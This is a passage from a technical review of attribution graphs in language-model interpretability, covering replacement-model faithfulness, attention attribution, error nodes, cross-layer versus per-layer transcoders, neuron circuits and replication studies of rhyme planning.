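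The reply works best when the prediction is specific. A researcher who tries many strengths can easily find one that makes "Austin" less likely, but changing the strength gives little control over which answer replaces it. "Sacramento" was the natural prediction once the groups had their names, and both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2 (2B) gave that answer. For "say _A" at −5, the only prediction was that the score of "DAG" would fall, so the freedom to choose the strength matters much more.

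Work on image generators shows some ways to make such tests stricter. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied attribution graphs to FLUX.1, a model that creates images from text. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. In ten experiments, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which, and chose from a list of answers that the researchers had written in advance.

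Mazur and colleagues also compared features chosen from the graph with features chosen in other ways. In one experiment, they tried to change a colour that the model tends to give an object by default. With the same number of changes allowed, features from the graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active together with the target. This comparison shows whether the graph helped or whether any related features would have worked as well.

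Blind judging matters less for the Dallas experiment, where a program reads the probabilities directly. A useful comparison there would be to push an equally large group of unrelated features just as hard, over the same layers, and check how often the answer changes. Choosing the layers and factors on some prompts and then testing them on new ones would answer the objection more directly.

### Checks across many features

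Case studies test a few chosen supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well graphs predict the effects of features in general. They had already found that a feature's influence on the output indicates its importance better than its activation does, and they extended the test to pairs of features.

On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how the activations of later features changed. They used constrained patching over three layers, starting with the feature's own layer, a choice they call arbitrary. They then compared the size of each change, relative to the later feature's original activation, with the influence between the two features in the graph.

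The average Spearman correlation between the pairs' influence and effect sizes was 0.72. It would be 1 if pairs with more influence always had larger effects, and about 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. In the three plotted examples, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

The result is good evidence that graphs can show which features affect each other, but it has limits. A correlation of 0.72 means that one ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, and some of the agreement must come from direct effects that the method nearly guarantees. Because influence has no sign, the researchers ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, so a graph could score well even if it often showed support as inhibition or the reverse. The experiment also tested only single features, so it does not show whether the supernodes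 are sensible groups.

A broader test compared the local replacement model with the original 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models at a single token position. Some changes altered an earlier feature, some pushed the residual stream in the direction that a feature responds to, and others pushed it in a random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted the model's normal activity from its changed activity to get a vector for the effect of the change. They then compared the two models' vectors using cosine similarity:

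$$\cos(\Delta_R, \Delta_O) = \frac{\Delta_R \cdot \Delta_O}{\lVert \Delta_R \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_O \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta_R$ is the effect in the replacement model and $\Delta_O$ is the effect in the original. The value is 1 if the two effects point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

One layer after the change, the similarity was about 0.8, an angle of roughly 37 degrees. In the more detailed results for the largest CLT, it ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. The normalised squared error, which also accounts for the size of the effects, was about 0.4.

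The differences grew over later layers. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, while their size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, the divisor changes with the residual stream and can limit how much a disturbance grows.

Larger CLTs reconstruct the model's normal activity better, but they were slightly less accurate in direction and had larger errors in magnitude. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a more faithful mechanism. PLTs were about as accurate in direction as CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but the errors of the largest PLTs grew slightly faster over later layers.

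The researchers also kept attention patterns fixed in both models during this test, so the measurements exclude any differences that would arise if the change affected where the original model attends.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the successful case studies, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the tension. The case studies are a much less demanding test, which partly explains the difference. They usually change several features at once, use the most effective layers, and check only whether other groups or answers go up or down. A graph can predict those directions correctly and still be wrong about the exact effect of one feature on another many layers later. Ending the patched range late probably also helps, since it leaves fewer layers in which errors can build up, but it also leaves fewer layers in which the original model's behavior could turn out to differ from the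 graph.

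## What does the graph leave out, and does it depend on the units chosen?

An intervention can only test what a graph contains. Attribution graphs omit why the model attended to a particular token, what caused the transcoder's errors, and all features that were inactive on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues published an example of each. The explanation also depends on the units, because graphs built from cross-layer features, per-layer features or the model's own neurons can lead to different explanations of the same answer.

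### Why the model attended to a token

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that the model repeated a word from the prompt, but not why it chose that word over the others.

Repetition of this kind is one of the best-understood behaviours of language models. It relies on induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Here, the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it the first time. Researchers had already used older methods to find this mechanism in models with two attention layers and no MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards.

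In another example, a multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the model's answer, B, comes mainly from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". Nothing in that path concerns the war or the year 1945. If the right answer had been C, the same graph with "C" in place of "B" would have been just as uninformative.

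Both failures occur because the local replacement model freezes attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" or to option B. In these prompts, most of the computation consists of determining where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the same is true of many kinds of prompts, and they avoided such cases in their main studies.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

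Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. Their method starts from the attention score, which a head calculates for each pair of token positions. The query position receives information, and the key position supplies it:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. A sparse autoencoder can write each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

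$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with a constant or an error}$$

where $a_i^q$ and $a_j^k$ are feature activations at the query and key positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' output vectors. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The program lists the terms by size, and the user reads the pairs at the top.

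The user also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. For each head $h$, the method therefore calculates a head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ describe how the head transforms the information it moves, and the last factor is how strongly the head attended from the target's position $p_t$ to the source's position $p_s$. A head has a large loading if it attended strongly and carried the source feature in a direction that matches the target feature.

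Head loadings are impractical in an ordinary transcoder graph because an edge can run through several heads in succession. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any one of them or stay in the residual stream, so there are 17 routes per layer. Over five layers, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes before counting the token positions along the way.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each route then includes at most one head. But edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the exact prompt. The researchers also tried two designs that add sparse units for attention, but errors built up over the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

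### What the method recovered

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the word before it, because "first name" features at "Sally" interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads carry over the information that the last word was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Their scores reflect a general preference for names and a more specific one for names of aunts and uncles.

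To test the second step, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for an aunt instead. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

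In the World War II question, the heads that lead to "B" tend to attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues report that they confirmed this mechanism through experiments such as suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C. They then investigated how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The inputs included features for 1945 as the year the war ended, but error nodes hid the other tokens' contributions. The new method therefore explains how the model found the option it had marked as correct, but not how it recognised the right year.

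When the model is asked whether bananas are yellow, one set of attention heads, called "concordance heads", attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set, called "discordance heads", does so if they conflict. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' query input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

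An ordinary graph would have been misleading here because it does not show which attention heads carried the information, and that was the clear difference between asking about yellow and asking about red. The features on "banana" that fed into the answer were similar for both questions, and their small differences did not explain the opposite answers.

### What attention attribution costs the user

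With 100 active features at each position, plus a constant and an error, a single attention score splits into 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. Each head has one such score for every pair of positions. Head loadings narrow down which scores to inspect, but the user still has to interpret two features per term instead of one.

Often, more than one pair of features is important. In a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" features interact with features for the token after "Mary", while aunt-and-uncle features independently interact with each other. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

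The list of terms explains a token's score, but not directly how much the head attends to that token. The model converts scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If "Sally" and the only other token both have a score of 3, each receives half of the attention. If the other token's score rises to 5, the share for "Sally" falls to 12%, although none of the terms in its own score have changed. The user therefore has to look at other positions too, and the method does not yet pick out the important ones automatically.

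Another approach is to simplify the model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared CLT graphs for ordinary GPT-2, a small model, with graphs for a version trained further to attend more sparsely. On average across ten graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge's attribution. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not use the same mechanisms as the original.

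In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small number of interpretable directions that an attention head uses to match queries with keys. Their method does not modify the model, but it explains attention heads and does not by itself produce a full attribution graph.

### Attention in the public tools

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted in their joint post of August 2025 that nobody had yet reproduced Kamath and colleagues' method on open models. The standard public software still freezes attention patterns, and Hanna and Ameisen used it that way in their 2026 study of planning.

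Neuronpedia's graphs with attention features come from what OpenMOSS calls a "complete replacement model", according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. The public tools therefore explain attention only for Qwen3-1.7B, and they don't use Kamath and colleagues' method.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a separate Anthropic viewer for attention heads. The viewer shows how a head behaves across a large body of text, much as a feature card does for a feature. This could help users interpret the heads behind an edge, but it does not add those heads to an attribution graph.

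### When error nodes end the trail

Error nodes can make a graph useless even when attention is not the problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to write password-stealing software, using scrambled letters and random capitals in the request. The model refused. The graph showed refusal-related features at the position where the answer began, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

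The reconstruction was poor, as one would expect for a prompt unlike the transcoder's training text. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has an average normalised error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 21.7%, but the error on an unusual prompt can be far higher. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that need explaining.

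More features reduce the error, but Ameisen and colleagues note that even their largest dictionaries do not have a feature for every concept the model may know. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that in many graphs of open models, error nodes were so common that they blocked the important circuits.

### Features that stayed inactive

A graph shows only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that another feature has switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote a refusal to guess, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model wrongly claims to know something, it may be because the familiar-name features suppressed the "can't answer" features when they should not have.

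An example with invented numbers shows how the graph leaves out what keeps a feature inactive. Suppose a question adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, and a familiar name adds −4. The total is −1, so the feature is inactive. The program leaves out the feature and both its incoming edges, including the −4 that kept the feature inactive. With an unfamiliar name, the total would be 3 and the feature would appear in the graph.

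The graph omits inhibition that turns a feature off completely, but it shows inhibition that only weakens one. If the familiar name had contributed −2, the total would be 1, and the user could see the negative edge.

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They then focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. A user can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but must first suspect what is missing. This is a limitation because one of the main attractions of attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for.

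Another option is to search for features that would become active if a single other feature were switched off. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this but do not test it. An exhaustive search over tens of millions of inactive features would take a lot of computation, and it would still miss any feature that several others suppress at once.

Looking beyond a single prompt does not solve the problem either. Researchers can calculate a virtual weight $V_{st}$ along the residual stream for any two features, but many of these weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

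$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

If feature $s$ always switches off feature $t$, at least one of the two activations is zero on every text, so the average of their product over many texts, $\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]$, is zero. The filter then removes the connection, however strong the inhibition is.

### Cross-layer or per-layer features

Researchers can change the units of a graph without changing the model. Most published comparisons favour CLTs over PLTs, but by very different margins:

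| Source | Measure | Prompts | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Average path length | One analogy about capitals | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Replacement score | One text completion | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Completeness | The same completion | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Replacement score | Average of 100 | 0.04 higher | |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Completeness | Average of 100 | 0.008 higher | |

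Ameisen and colleagues chose their two prompts to illustrate the difference, so the gap of 0.24 in replacement score does not estimate the usual benefit. *Cross-Layer TopK* gives a better idea of the average for one recent design, in which both types of transcoder had 360 active features per token. A variant of its CLT with 289 active features was no better than the PLT on replacement and had the lowest completeness of the four designs tested.

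Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared several transcoders for GPT-2 on 260 prompts. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs, even with a similar number of parameters, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". The researchers also trained a transcoder to make the replacement model's output closer to the original's. This worked, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a replacement model can predict the next token better while its graphs get worse.

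Shorter paths are easier to trace. In a long PLT chain, such as the seven Copenhagen features in the Zagreb example, one missing feature can prevent the user from tracing the path back to the prompt. A CLT avoids this risk by merging the chain, but it also hides how the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT has a different causal structure from the model, which raises the risk that its mechanisms will differ too.

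Ameisen and colleagues write that they "cannot guarantee that the replacement model has learned the same mechanisms". Even a CLT with no error on its training data might compute its outputs differently from the original model and fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that varied training data and the need to match every layer will limit the problem.

### Do cross-layer transcoders learn shortcuts?

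The strongest published criticism is that training actively encourages CLTs to skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes this case with a model whose mechanism the researchers set by hand. The model takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

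$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1; otherwise both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which equals 1 only if both pairs differ. The model therefore needs two steps, and its second layer relies entirely on the first.

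The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second. It learned eight features that read the original inputs, including one for each of the four input combinations that make the statement true. These features wrote the outputs of both layers directly. A graph of this CLT would show a single step from inputs to answer. A PLT trained on the same model also reproduced it perfectly but kept the second step.

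The training penalty helps explain the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues penalise a feature according to the length of the single vector formed by joining all its output vectors. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for large values, so additional outputs can add even less to it. The penalty is therefore often smaller when an early feature writes the result of a later step than when a separate feature represents that step.

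The longer version of the paper, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes tests for the same tendency in real models. In CLTs for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In graphs of Gemma-2 (2B), nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers, while the PLT's contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

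This evidence is less conclusive than the toy model's. A CLT is supposed to move repeated features into early layers, so a concentration there could come from useful merging as well as from skipped steps. The researchers say the two can look identical.

Their most detailed real example is the text of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2 (2B) has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains features that promote forms of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs in general. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

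The researchers found no equivalent of the verb features in the CLT graph, where the important features were linked mostly to the first two layers. The two graphs therefore support different explanations. In the PLT graph, the model appears to combine general grammar with a memorised correction, while in the CLT graph it appears to simply look up the memorised text.

The steering results show that the verb features have an effect that the CLT graph leaves out. They do not show that the rest of the PLT graph is right, and the researchers acknowledge that it may include intermediate steps that the model does not perform. A commenter on the post objected that one missing feature is not evidence of a general bias. Another argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on numbers other than +1 and −1.

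The researchers propose penalising each layer's output vector separately, so that writing to four layers would incur a penalty of 4 instead of 2. They had not yet tested this. A commenter who tried it on CLTs for Qwen-3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also make CLTs take less compute to train.

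### Using the model's own neurons

Graphs made of neurons avoid reconstruction errors and the shortcuts introduced by a transcoder. The usual objection is that every behaviour involves too many neurons for the graph to be readable. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. Then they kept the top neurons and set all others to their average activation. If the preference remained, the chosen neurons were enough to produce it. As a check, they set the chosen neurons to their averages and left the rest alone, which should remove the preference. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs.

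About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Two changes from earlier work made this possible. First, Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, directly after its nonlinear function, while earlier comparisons used the numbers in the MLP's output vector. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives each activation a distinct role, while each number in the output vector mixes contributions from many neurons.

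Second, they replaced a common way of estimating each neuron's effect with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for the older method. This closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features.

The finding challenges the assumption that neuron circuits must be large, but the experiment compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues had found that CLTs and PLTs both did better than neurons, but only after setting weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious test, which keeps all the neurons, is missing. So neither study shows whether ordinary neurons can match a CLT in an attribution graph.

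A few neurons can also have many connections. When Arora and colleagues tested edges as well, they needed about 100,000 to preserve more than 80% of the preference for the correct verb. They agree that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Individual neurons can nevertheless have a clear role. On 50 questions about state capitals, the researchers changed the strength of one neuron that is active on "is" in sentences about capitals. In most cases, this made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. They also steered the six groups of neurons from their version of the Dallas graph, and steering any group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer.

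Using neurons as the units does not solve the attention problem, because Arora and colleagues also freeze attention patterns. They also have to replace the nonlinear function inside each neuron with a linear approximation that applies only to the prompt being studied. The edges of a neuron graph therefore still describe a simplified version of the model.

### Neurons and transcoders on the same prompts

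Patel and colleagues compared neurons in Gemma-2 (2B) with per-layer transcoder features on 100 questions about capitals. They used the same language model to describe the units and sort them into supernodes. Neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron needed a separate description for each sign.

| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
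| Units placed in a supernode | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a supernode | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Patel and colleagues take the lower share as a sign that many neurons do not represent a clear concept. In an example about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group and the neuron graph did not. In another, about Wilmington, Delaware, the transcoder graph had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that the neuron graph lacked.

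However, the researchers kept 150 neurons per graph so that a similar number of units would end up in groups. A stricter limit might have raised the share by removing the least important neurons. The measure also depends on how well a language model can describe a neuron from text samples, so a neuron without a clear description could still be important to the answer.

Better descriptions might therefore narrow the gap. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

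### Addition shows a limit of all these units

Some patterns are hard to see with any of these units. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations similar to trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show lookup features for particular combinations of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry.

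Ameisen and colleagues explain why lookup features appear. A feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold, so its total input for the sum $x + y$ has the form $p(x) + q(y) + b$. This means that

$$\text{input}(1,4) + \text{input}(2,3) = \text{input}(1,3) + \text{input}(2,4)$$

If a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two problems add up to more than twice the threshold. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold, which means the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore cannot represent "the sum is 5" in a single step from the two numbers, and features for particular combinations provide the intermediate step.

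The same constraint applies to neurons that add up their inputs in this way, so the lookup step is not just a product of the transcoder. The two accounts of addition may be compatible, since Ameisen and colleagues think their features show more and less precise versions of the trigonometric method. But a user who sees only the graph would find separate lookup features and no sign of the helix that may connect them.

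## Do other researchers find the same circuits?

The person who draws a supernode diagram chooses the units, the groups and the strength of the interventions. The diagram becomes more credible if other people arrive at the same explanation, but agreement can take several forms:

| Form of agreement | Have researchers tested it? |
|---|---|
| The same tool finds a similar circuit in another model | Yes, in Gemma, Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models |
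| Another tool finds the same mechanism behind the same behaviour | Yes, in open models, but not in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private |
| Another person labels and groups the same graph in the same way | Not in any of the studies in this section |

If a second model uses a different circuit, the explanation of the first model may still be right, because models can solve the same task in different ways. But if two tools disagree about the same model, at least one of them gives an incomplete or wrong account.

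The best test case is how models write rhyming poems, because four later studies followed up Anthropic's original finding.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have picked the rhyme first and written towards it, but the researchers expected it to improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

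The graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model plans the word in advance. Features on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, the character that ends the line, before the model has written any of the second line. The planned-word features then feed "say rabbit" features just before the last word.

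The researchers tested where the plan matters by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The suppression is weak evidence about location, because the planning features are active only at the newline. Adding the "green" feature is more informative, since the researchers could do so at any position.

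The researchers also made a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line, where the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose wording that led to "habit" instead, so the plan affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Finally, they added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include close synonyms.

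Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model does not always plan. They also estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The carrot poem is therefore good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does.

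### What would count against a plan

Hanna and Ameisen turned this case into a definition that an experiment can contradict. Given a prompt of $n$ tokens, a model plans for a token or concept $t$ if it has an internal representation of $t$ that does both of the following:

1. It causes the model to output $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$ (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write a context in which $t$ fits (backward planning).

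Both conditions make predictions about the text the model writes, so a well-chosen label cannot make a wrong explanation pass. The first condition would fail if the model still wrote "rabbit" after someone suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline. The second would fail if the last word changed but the words before it suited the old rhyme as well as the new one.

For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". Suppressing that representation could stop the model from naming Austin later, which would satisfy the first condition. But the next word would be "is" no matter which city is the capital, so the representation does not shape the context and does not meet the second condition.

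Smaller Qwen-3 models fail the second condition in a simple counting task. They can work out that one dog remains but still write "there are 1 dog", because the number does not influence the verb before it.

The first condition also rules out a common type of evidence. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads a property from a language model's internal activity, and treat its success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from activity at the end of the prompt. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The information the probe read therefore had little effect on what the models wrote, at least from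 that position alone.

### Gemma-2 improvises on the same prompt

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) had already tested the carrot couplet on Gemma-2 (2B) with similar criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Their paper shares no authors with the original, whereas Emmanuel Ameisen and Callum McDougall each worked on both the original and one of the later studies.

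They used sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders and looked for planning in three steps:

1. Find a small set of features that together recover at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token.
2. Keep the features that directly promote a word the model will write later.
3. Suppress those features early. The model counts as planning if its next token changes, at least one token before the later word changes, and the later word disappears.

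Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature at any point in the line passed the whole test. When the researchers inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand, they found one group of features for sounds and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The researchers concluded that Gemma probably combines sound and meaning at the end of the line, which is the improvisation Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Claude.

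The second step limits this conclusion because it would discard a feature for the sound "-it", which could represent a looser plan without promoting any particular word. The test is fair for whole-word plans like those in Claude, but it cannot rule out that Gemma prepares a rhyme sound in advance.

The same model does plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 tasks that it solves and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They could not classify the other 36. In one of the planned cases, the model has to sort a list by the second item of each entry. It does this by writing a comma and then a sorting rule that contains the number 1. Features for that "1" are already active when the model writes the comma. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

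### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the original result, because Claude is proprietary and cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computing power to train. They used a much simpler tool on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's activity at one token and layer. The difference between two averages gives a steering vector:

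$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}}\right)$$

Adding $s$ at the last word of the first line made all the models use the new rhyme in the second line. Most produced it about as often as they normally produce a correct rhyme. As in Anthropic's experiments, the researchers chose the layer and position with the largest effect, so these results are the best case.

To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might still write "trick". All the models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line led towards it. This also worked for lines the models had written under steering.

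Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models, but their results match the Claude case less closely than that suggests. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma-2 (9B) and Gemma-3 (27B). Also, most of their experiments changed a rhyme sound, whereas Claude had features for particular words. When they steered these two Gemma models towards "light" or "night", the probabilities changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 and 50 in Gemma-3.

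They then looked for the parts of Gemma-2 (9B) that carry the rhyme to the second line. In four couplets, they left the model unsteered but gave two attention heads the activity they would have had under steering. They measured the preference for the steered wording over the original as a difference in logits. In a couplet about a brick house, this difference was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 when only the two heads changed. The heads therefore accounted for

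$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. The other three couplets gave 59%, 66% and 93%. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line as well as to the newline. In Gemma-3 (27B), blocking attention to either token still left the model able to plan, while blocking both left it unable to rhyme well. The newline is therefore not the only source of the rhyme in these models.

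*Where's the Plan?*, a paper at ICML 2026, supports part of this account with different methods. Its probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in all three model families tested. Changing the activity there affected the rhyme in Gemma-3 (27B) but had almost no effect in the other models, as with the animals in the story experiment. In Gemma-3 (27B), control passes from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. The researchers traced this handover to five attention heads, which recover about 90% of the line break's capacity to route the rhyme. Two separate studies therefore agree on where the planned rhyme is stored in this model, which is better evidence than a similar diagram of a different model would be.

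### Qwen-3 looks back for its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen came closest to repeating the original method. They drew attribution graphs of Qwen-3 models completing couplets, then labelled and grouped the features by hand. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time on a set of 985 first lines. The researchers traced up to 100 successful couplets for each model.

In the larger models, they found a circuit that does most of its work late in the second line:

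1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. A few tokens before the end, "near end of line" features become active.
3. These make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the position.
4. The heads copy the rhyme sound from there, and the model uses it to choose the last word.

Standard graphs cannot show why the heads look back, so the researchers tested that step separately. Suppressing the "end of line" features on the first line cut rhyming accuracy below 20% in all but the smallest model, on couplets the models had originally rhymed correctly. Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the second line made these models rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

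They tested their first condition, forward planning, by setting the original rhyme features to −3 times their activation at the end of the first line and features for another rhyme to 7 times theirs. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they do some forward planning. To test the second condition, backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original and the steered lines and asked the model to complete both, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both. The steered wording had not made the new rhyme noticeably more likely, so the evidence for backward planning was weak.

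This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Their test hides the first line, so the wording of the second is the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line visible and steer strongly, which could outweigh a weak clue in the wording. A fair comparison would run both tests on the same couplets and models.

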